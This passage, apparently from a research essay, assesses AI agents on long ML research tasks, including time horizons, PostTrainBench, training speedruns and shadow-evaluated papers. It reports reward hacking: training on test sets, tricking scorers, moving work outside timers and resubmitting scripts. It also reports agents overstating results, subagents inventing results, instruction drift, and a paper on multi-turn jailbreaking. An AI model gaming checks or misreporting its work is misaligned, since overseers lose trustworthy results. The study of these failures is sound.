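where λ is the failure rate and *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, not the time the agent spends. Success falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks will complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

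A constant failure rate also determines the 80% horizon, the length of task that the agent completes 80% of the time. It equals the 50% horizon times ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, this predicts 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

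Claude Mythos Preview shows a larger gap. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, so a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. The measured 80% horizon was 3.1 hours.

Taken at face value, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and 50% horizon of 16 hours imply that its failure rate falls during a task, from about 7% per hour in the first 3.1 hours to less than 4% per hour between then and 16 hours. A rising failure rate would bring the two horizons closer together, because the agent would fail rarely at first and much more often later. If the rate grew in proportion to time, for example, the 80% horizon would be 0.57 of the 50% horizon, or about 9 hours. Ord changed his view in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on.

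### Why the curve cannot settle it

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate never changes within a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 5 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours.

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 hours | 62% | 98% | 80% |
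| 16 hours | 11% | 90% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is 3.4 hours and the 50% horizon is about 16 hours, close to Mythos Preview's figures. The overall failure rate seems to fall because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at moderate lengths, so making tasks even longer mainly adds failures on the easy ones, where the rate is low. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

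METR's method also limits what the two horizons can show. METR fits a smooth curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths and reads both horizons off it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that for this type of curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, where β is the curve's steepness. The ratio between the horizons therefore depends only on the steepness. A steepness of 1 gives a ratio of exactly 0.25, and Mythos Preview's two figures correspond to a steepness of about 0.85. Ord had found that a curve with a constant failure rate, for which the ratio is always 0.322, fitted the 2025 data about as well overall. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is also only a lower bound, because METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

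Zhao goes further and proves that when the ratio is below a quarter, the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish these cases.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate rises during a run. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises, two one-hour successes are more likely, because the second hour of the longer task is riskier than the first. Zhao therefore compares how often agents succeed in one run with how often they succeed in both of two separate runs.

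The results are evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon for a single run. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's own analysis of METR's original data, all five frontier models showed signs of a failure rate that rises within tasks. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

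This is not yet good evidence that agents lose track. Zhao's method assumes that separate runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The same result could appear if human time is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for an agent. To find out, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

Experiments of this kind outside machine learning research disagree. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) lengthened generated tasks and fitted three shapes of curve to the results. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance held up until a certain length and then dropped sharply, which is closer to the sudden collapses that Wang and colleagues saw. The study did not report fitting a curve in which the failure rate gradually falls. It also found that the type of task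 affected the decline almost as much as the choice of model, so these results may be a poor guide to how agents perform over a week of machine learning experiments.

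## Do agents misjudge their own results?

Agents misjudge their own results, most clearly when they mistake a lucky measurement for progress. They also claim more than they have achieved and raise scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, but these habits may come from what developers trained the models to pursue rather than from poor judgement.

Suppose an agent reports that it has made a training script 1% faster, but the script is actually no faster. If the agent timed the new version once, happened to get a quick run and believed the result, it made an honest error. If it repeated the measurement, saw the gain disappear and still reported 1%, it overstated its result. If it moved some of the work out of the timed part of the script, so that the same work appeared to take less time, it committed reward hacking.

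The agent's log helps to tell these apart because it shows what the agent had seen before it wrote its report. An agent that reports a gain it has already disproved has read its experiment correctly, so better statistics would not help. Developers train many models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which could teach a model to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. But the log doesn't always show why an agent left a failed check out of its report. The agent may have done so because the check is no longer in the text it can read, which is a problem of coherence.

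### How luck can look like progress

GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the NanoGPT script in METR's (2026) experiment. Suppose an agent tries that many versions and none is better than the original. The measured times will still vary from run to run. Say the script takes 85 seconds on average and the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds (both figures are invented).

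About one run in 740 is more than three standard deviations faster than average. With 650 versions, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets such a run. The fastest of the 650 will on average be 3.1 standard deviations, or 0.93 seconds, faster than average, so the agent will seem to have found a 1.1% speed-up. That is about as large as the real gain METR found for GPT-5.5.

| Versions tried, none better than the original | Lead of the fastest, in standard deviations | Apparent speed-up |
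|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 650 | 3.1 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.4% |

The first ten versions already produce half of the illusion, so an agent that tries only a few ideas is not safe from it.

Choosing the fastest version also exaggerates real gains. Suppose the versions' true speeds do differ, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Real differences then make up a tenth of the total variance, since 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1. The fastest version will look about 1 second faster than average, but on average only 0.1 seconds of that will be real. The agent has picked a better version than most but overestimates the gain tenfold.

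Agents run the same risk on MLE-bench when they choose a model by its score on a small validation set. A similar selection affects public reports of AI systems' contributions to research, which METR notes are biased towards successes.

### What it costs to check

To check whether the 0.93-second lead is real, an agent has to run the winning version again. Nobody chose the new runs for being fast, so their average isn't biased. Averaging 40 runs also shrinks the noise by a factor of √40, from 0.3 seconds to about 0.05. If the version is no better than the original, its new average will almost always fall within 0.1 seconds of 85, and the lead will disappear. METR's re-validation worked this way.

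Checking one version with 40 runs would cost about $20. The runs take 85 seconds each, or 57 minutes in total, on the speedrun's eight H100 processors, and Rank and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. Checking all 650 versions this way would cost $12,000 to $15,000, more than the $10,000 that each of METR's agents could spend. A sensible agent would work in stages. For less than $70 in total, it could run the 20 fastest versions four more times each and then run the best one 40 times.

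Small gains are harder to confirm. A true speed-up of 0.1% saves 0.085 seconds, and the agent would need about 112 runs for a gain of that size to be three standard errors above zero. With fewer runs, it may discard a real improvement as easily as it accepts a false one. An agent that discards real improvements will look as if it lacks ideas. This may partly explain why the agents Prime Intellect tested got such different results from similar ideas.

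### What a PostTrainBench score measures

On PostTrainBench, agents can run the benchmark's scoring program at any time, so they rarely have to guess how well they are doing. But Rank and colleagues found agents breaking the rules in ways that raised their scores.

The base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each agent trains every model for every benchmark, which makes 28 tasks. The strongest agents did each task three times, for 84 runs per agent. An agent starts each run without any training data or code.

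The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of benchmark *i* is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the versions that the models' developers post-trained and the base score to the models before any training. On function calling, where a model must turn a request into a correct command for another program, the scores are 85.0% and 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. On graduate-level science questions the gap is only 27.7 points, so each point there counts three times as much.

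The best agent in the March 2026 paper was Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares its results with those of the base models, with and without a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
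| Science questions | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Python programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Base models often lose points by answering in the wrong format. They score 8.5% on the science questions, where guessing would give 25%. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

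The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 5.1 points higher overall than the base models given a few examples. Function calling alone contributes 5.5 points to that lead (a gain of 74.2 times a weight of 0.0746). On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the base models.

The ranking of the top agents is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, 1.8 points behind Opus 4.6. Based on the variation across each agent's three runs, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rank and colleagues report a score of 27.9% for the best agent, which is still within the range they consider easy to reach.

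Poor judgement of results explains only part of the remaining gap. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Agents often wrote several versions of the training script, changing the data and settings but keeping the same basic method. Only agents running Claude models used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and always after supervised fine-tuning. Rank and colleagues think agents will probably need reinforcement learning, training data from stronger models or new methods to approach the official score of about 50%.

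Many agents also decided too early that they had finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. Within each scaffold, longer runs tended to score higher, although better agents may have run longer because they had more useful work to do. Extra time would not have helped every agent. Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit.

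### How one agent beat Google's version

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's official post-trained version scored 67%. Agents also beat the official version of SmolLM3-3B on function calling (91% to 84%) and of Gemma-3-4B on the science questions (33% to 31%), though by smaller margins.

The agent had ten processor hours, while official post-training can take thousands. But Google's version also had to do well at many other things. The result shows that agents can succeed when they have a narrow target and a clear score, though it doesn't show that they could produce Google's model.

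GPT-5.1 Codex Max's record on this benchmark is also a reason for some caution. In its 12 function-calling runs, it trained on the test questions with three of the four base models. A run gets the base model's score if a language model acting as judge detects this, so the judge presumably didn't flag the 89% run. The agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling.

Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but much of it looks like honest error. The public copy of the dataset labels the test questions "train", and the agent often didn't realise what they were. It had written in its logs that it should keep test questions out of the training data. It would have found the overlap if it had checked a sample of its data against the benchmark.

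### When agents knew the rule

Other violations are much harder to explain as mistakes. When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge flagged contamination 23 times across five of them. Some agents loaded a whole test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 did this with the 448 science questions and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit to them. Others copied test problems into data they labelled synthetic, or studied which test questions the model had failed and wrote training examples to match. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied programming problems but kept the logic and tests identical.

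Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, eight of them on the Python programming benchmark. Rank and colleagues see a pattern in which more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules, but the evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall, at 21.6%, and received no flags. The judge can also miss violations or report false ones.

Following the rules would probably not have raised Opus 4.6's score much. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, so the agent lost points whenever the judge caught it breaking the rules. The highest average any agent achieved on the programming benchmark was 42.4%. If Opus 4.6 had matched that instead of scoring 24.7%, its overall score would have risen by about 1.9 points, to 25.1%.

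A few agents openly recorded what they had done. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made instruction-tuned model, which the rules forbade, and explained this in the notes to its script. Gemini 3 Pro changed a model's configuration to trick the scoring program into using a different conversation format, then mentioned the change in its final message. Neither agent misread its result. The scores alone would have been misleading, but anyone who read these disclosures could have rejected the work straight away.

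Agents sometimes corrected themselves too. One Claude agent noticed that a ready-made model was good at function calling, reread the instructions and went back to the base model it was supposed to train.

### A faster image classifier

The same mixture of real progress and rule-bending appeared in another speedrun in 2026. The aim is to train a model as fast as possible, on one A100 graphics processor, to classify correctly 94% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. They started from the fastest known solution, which took 1.98 seconds.

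Fable 5 improved on this solution by 22.0% according to the timer the agents used. The evaluators then removed the changes that only affected the timing and ran the remaining solution 200 times. The real improvement was 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. It came mainly from training first on shrunken images, which are quicker to process, and later on full-sized ones. Contestants had used this technique on a larger image collection, ImageNet, but it did not appear in the public CIFAR-10 records.

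Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the fastest solution. Both considered using smaller images, but neither tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed this good idea but gave it up because it wrongly believed that a known solution already used something like it. It could have tested that belief in seconds, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain its failure.

The evaluators then gave these two models an older solution, which they sped up by about 23% as measured by the timer. Most of that gain came from shortening the training schedule, which the evaluators had deliberately made slightly too long so that the starting script would reliably reach 94%. Part of the measured speedup therefore came from removing training time that the evaluators had added.

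All three models tried to change what the timer measured, but Fable 5 did so more often and more skilfully. Some of its changes moved work outside the timed part of the run. It also resubmitted equivalent versions of a script, hoping to get a faster machine. This exploits the same statistical effect seen with the 650 NanoGPT versions, except that Fable 5 knew the script was no faster. In its notes, it called only changes to the training method and the low-level code "genuine", but it did not seem to regard the other changes as cheating.

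Fable 5 often made these changes after it had declared its work complete. The scaffold would tell it to keep improving until the budget ran out, and it would then look for other ways to lower the measured time. A scaffold that prevented o1 from stopping early nearly doubled its score on PaperBench. But when a stronger agent has already made most of the real gains it can find, preventing it from stopping may mainly produce reward hacking.

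Fable 5's reports could also be wrong about where a gain had come from. In one attempt, it made almost no real improvement but claimed credit for several features of the script it had started with. It also reported an original time of about 12 seconds, although the first time in its log was about 2.2 seconds. The agent may have overstated its work, or it may have lost track of which parts of the script were its own.

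### Rediscovering a training method

The researchers behind these speedruns could check a claim by rerunning the final script. A claim to have discovered a new training technique is harder to judge, because the technique has to be new as well as effective. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked agents to discover such a technique in a test called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

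For this test, Epoch AI picks a technique from a recent paper that the model has never seen and measures how much the technique improves results. The agent then has to match that improvement with a technique that is new to it. The first round used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments. The agents also overstated their success, and Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

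An agent could easily misjudge a gain of that size in good faith. Suppose SDPO raised a model's score on a 500-question test from 50% to 60%. An agent that achieved 15% of that gain would have raised the score by 1.5 points, but the standard error of a score near 50% on 500 questions is 2.2 points. From a single evaluation, the agent could not tell whether its technique worked. It might then report a success it had no good reason to believe in, or drop a technique worth developing.

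These agents were much further from matching the human result than Fable 5 was on Prime Intellect's speedrun track, probably in part because combining known techniques was not enough here. But so far InnovationEval has compared agents with only one human technique, and an unusually good technique would make any agent look weak.

A score of 15% also doesn't show why the agents gained so little. An agent that never thinks of a good technique and one that finds it but abandons it after a noisy trial will both end up with a small gain. More honest reports would not change the score. Better judgement during the project could raise it, but only if the agents had promising techniques that they tested badly or gave up too soon.

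## What happens when no score tells the agent how it is doing?

Without a score, an agent has to decide which ideas deserve more work and whether its results are good enough. In the most detailed test of this so far, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research projects. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours, settled for weak negative findings and wrote papers that graders rejected.

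Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. The agent works on the central question of a strong unpublished paper, so it can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, grade the result as they would a conference submission.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, credits for graphics processors, a Linux machine and the open web. It could check its remaining time and money at any time, hand work to subagents (helper agents that start with a clean history) and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

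The original limit was five days. The team added a sixth day because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated "weak reject". The team also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research.

### The two questions

One question, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerned a language model's persona, the stable character it shows in conversation. Training a model to be more formal, for example, changes its weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction, and shifting the weights along that direction makes the model more or less formal. The agent had to find out whether such directions could describe, measure and control personas. An existing rival technique, activation steering, changes the signals inside a model while it runs.

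The other question came from a group that included researchers at the University of Toronto. It concerns TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital could give it the records of past patients with their diagnoses, and it would predict diagnoses for new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when a change is harmless, such as a switch to different units. The alarm could use the model's internals but not the new patients' true diagnoses. The design also had to use a feature specific to this type of model.

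### Six approaches in fourteen hours

In trial runs, agents committed to one approach too early. The instructions for the main runs therefore set aside 48 hours for exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough.

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours. It decided that signals from inside the model could not produce a better alarm, and set out to write a paper saying so. It never changed course again, although more than 100 hours of the original five days remained.

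It then worked competently towards that paper. Four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the fault and fixed it. When a repeat of the experiment on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "weak reject". It declared the work complete with three and a half hours left. After the extension it submitted a final draft, again rated "weak reject", with two hours and 59% of its model budget left.

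One of the finished paper's two main findings was that no alarm can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs look the same. This follows almost directly from the question, because the alarm never sees the new outcomes. If a bank's new loan applicants look exactly like its old ones but default more often, an alarm that sees only their applications can't detect the change.

The other finding was that signals from inside the model do no better than methods that ignore its internals. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original study, wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tried don't work. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no internal signal could work. The agent's measurements were therefore probably right, but it inferred too much from them.

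The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On artificial data it beat two established methods, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real data its score fell to 0.60. Nguyen thought the alarm largely copied published methods, but he could not tell which because the main text and the appendix described different tests.

### The personas run

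The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. A quick test of the first method gave basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

The agent had hoped to show that a trained trait carries over to behaviour the model was not trained on. An early test found no such effect, so the agent withdrew the claim and used much of its computing to repeat the negative finding in models of several sizes. When a reviewer gave its first draft 3 out of 10, it ran the stronger experiments the reviewer demanded. One of them compared weight changes with activation steering on the same training budget and overturned the draft's main claim. On the extra day the agent tried a new method, which was probably the closest either agent came to starting again, but the method failed after nine hours of tests on three processors.

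David Africa, who led the original study, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand and that its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. He also thought its main measure might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait in the model's output. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed.

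One of the agent's findings did surprise him. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### The grades

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
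| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they ran onto a tenth page and the limit is nine. The personas paper had no charts of its results in the main text and cited 16 works, while the original study had 15 figures and cited 52 works.

Both graders did praise the literature reviews and the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. They also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the fault in the scaffold. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it every time.

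The team found no significant reward hacking either. Unlike some of the agents on PostTrainBench and those that Owen and Bye tested, these two agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them as they found evidence against them. Some of the coauthors argued that settling early for a negative result is itself close to reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper.

### Five failures

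The first failure Kirgis and colleagues name is poor judgement of what good research requires. The agents rejected ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and these tests could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose a good idea has a 30% chance of showing a statistically clear benefit in a small test. An agent that runs the test once and moves on will discard the idea 70% of the time. With four times the data, the chance of detecting the same benefit would rise to about 72% (for a one-sided test at the 5% level). The agents also started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one.

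The agents were also poor at finding creative ways to repair a design. Their initial ideas were good, but when those failed, they did not reframe the question or think of a stronger test. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

A researcher without a new idea can still backtrack, which means abandoning a dead end and going back to exploring. The agents backtracked only on a small scale, by rerunning an experiment or adding a check. They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, even though they used subagents constantly for other jobs.

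The agents also showed poor awareness of their resources. According to the trade publication R&D World, the two runs used about $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't realise this because they learned about deadlines from human writing.

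The last failure is instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early and later ignores it. Both agents broke the length limits and the rules about exploration time. The team had also bought each agent one review from refine.ink, the best of the AI reviewing tools, but only one agent used it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to context compaction, but the scaffold may also have contributed. Because of a fault in the scaffold, the team had to make it restart the session after every crash, and each restart lost some of the agent's accumulated context. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run.

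### Why the agents answered criticism with caveats

Each agent had a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It usually gave good reasons, and several matched what the human graders wrote later. Nguyen objected mainly that the TabPFN agent had drawn a general conclusion from a few failures. The agent's reviewer had already pointed out that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics could not show that no advantage exists.

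The drafts kept failing because their main faults were in the experiments, which the revisions hardly changed. A caveat can correct an overstated claim. For example, the agent can change "no internal signal works" to "none of the six signals we tested works", which makes the sentence true, but the paper still has only six tests and no working alarm. After enough of these changes, the agents had honest papers with very little in them. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for its honesty and still gave it the lowest possible score.

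Kirgis and colleagues offer two reasons why the agents did not see that they needed a new design. The AI reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An agent that thinks its paper is almost good enough to accept has reason to polish it rather than start again.

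Both agents also trusted the wrong reviewer, a free online tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. It recommended accepting some of the early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendations in their final reports although the other reviewers disagreed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on writing whole papers, also concludes that nobody should rely on this tool alone.

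If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. These runs can't show whether the reviewers have that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To find out whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time limit and model budget. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and the agent had to continue.

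This agent spent its money too quickly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and began to test its best candidate at a larger scale only when most of the budget had gone. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices, and the team saw no new contribution in it.

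It improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding a real dataset in which the new data differed from the old. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. The published expert reviews cover only the two Opus 4.8 papers, so the verdict on this paper is the research team's own.

The repeat makes it much less likely that the fault in the first scaffold caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general, because the team gave the agent nearly the same instructions and spent less time adapting them to Codex.

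### How much two questions can show

The study covers two questions and five runs. Two runs were pilots with the model's extended reasoning switched off. They produced worse papers, which the team did not send to the graders.

Two rejections are compatible with a wide range of success rates. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even with a success rate of 77%, two failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The main evidence against the agents is therefore in the logs and reviews, which show the same mistakes in every run and overall scores far below the bar for acceptance.

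The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment on his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a standard that an outside reviewer would not have used. But many of the objections, such as the circular measure and the appendix that contradicts the main text, don't depend on how the grader would have approached the question. The agents' own reviewers, who had no rival paper, raised several of them too.

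The agents also had to submit something, whereas a human researcher with nothing to report after two weeks can put the project aside. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative paper. That would explain why the agent wrote up a weak result at the deadline, but it explains less well why the agent stopped looking for a better one on the first day.

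Members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they disclose that this may have affected both the design and their reading of the logs. They recruited collaborators with other views and asked twelve of them for predictions before the runs. The median prediction was that the agents had a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. Seven of the twelve expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main cause of any failure, which is what the team found. They may have been right, or the expectation may have influenced the finding. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and the team reported that this did not happen. So the researchers were at least willing to report results that contradicted their group's expectations.

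### Would more time or a better scaffold have helped?

The agents had six days and far less computing than the original authors, who spent months on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues defend these limits on the grounds that each agent had to answer only one question from a larger paper, and that the original authors had helped to set a budget large enough for it. Neither of the main runs used up its resources, and the graders complained about the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. The team therefore thinks that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

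The extra day is a small test of this argument. Both agents used it, but neither paper improved enough to satisfy even the agents' own reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also found that computing power was not the bottleneck for its agents. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception because it ran out of money before it could properly test its best candidate. A larger budget might have given it a stronger result, but better planning would have done so at no extra cost.

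Before the runs, three of the twelve people surveyed thought a better scaffold could fix a failure of this kind, and eight thought it might. The team had already tried to build one by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilot runs and asking it to rewrite the scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 drew broad conclusions from a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems.

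A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay by members of the core team, commented that the study had mostly tested the scaffold, the software around the model. Tracking the budget, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in reviewers all depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The objection is strongest for resource awareness and instruction drift, because a scaffold could stop an agent from writing before hour 48 or reject a ten-page paper. It is harder to see how a simple rule could identify the experiment that would rescue a failing project.

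Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. No results appear to be public yet.

### Creativity, judgement or fixation

The coauthors agree on what the agents did but disagree about why. Some blame a lack of creativity, because the agents had nothing good to propose once their first ideas failed. Others blame poor judgement or faulty logic, such as drawing a general conclusion from six failed signals. A third view is that the agents became fixed on an early belief and could no longer take in evidence against it, which some coauthors call epistemic lock-in.

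These explanations call for different fixes, and an experiment could help separate them. Researchers could stop a run at hour fourteen and give a fresh agent the question and a plain list of what had failed. If the fresh agent proposed a promising new design, fixation would be the more likely cause, since the model was able to produce one. If it proposed only small variations on the failed approaches, a lack of creativity would be more likely. If it proposed a good design but dropped it after one small test, the problem would be poor judgement.

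The logs already contain some evidence for each view. The personas agent dropped two methods without testing them because the first looked promising, so a lack of ideas is an unlikely explanation. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, so it was not fixed on one, but it treated its negative conclusion as settled for the next five days.

### What an acceptance by blind reviewers shows

AI systems have done better when they submitted papers to ordinary peer review, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Workshops are generally easier to get into than the main conference.

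Intology, the company behind the other system, Zochi, reports that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted Zochi's paper, which describes an automatic way to get past a language model's safety training over several turns of conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues describe this help twice, and one of the descriptions says that people also helped with an internal review and the replies to the reviewers.

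Both cases show that an AI system can sometimes write a paper that satisfies reviewers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it can do so, partly because peer review is so noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. If each committee accepts 25% of papers and half of those choices overlap, then each accepts 12.5% of papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on 25% of all papers.

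A developer can also take advantage of the noise, because generating another paper costs little. Suppose a system writes only weak papers, each with a 10% chance of getting past the reviewers. With 20 submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the developer announces one acceptance and doesn't mention the other 19 submissions, the system looks far better than it is. Sakana AI's result is easier to interpret because we know that three papers went to the reviewers.

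Blind reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS does not expect them to check every line. Nguyen saw that the agent's alarm resembled two published methods because he works on the same problem. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might well have missed this. But blind reviewers, unlike the researcher in a shadow evaluation, have no answer of their own to prefer. Combining a shadow evaluation with blind graders would reduce both the risk of missing such a resemblance and the risk of favouring one's own answer.

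### Agents that choose their own questions

People supplied the research question in the shadow evaluations, but later experiments let agents choose that too, within a broad research area. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent did this five times, each time taking its question through to a revised paper. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard for a workshop and below that for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' ratings with human decisions.

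*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that ran from August to November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

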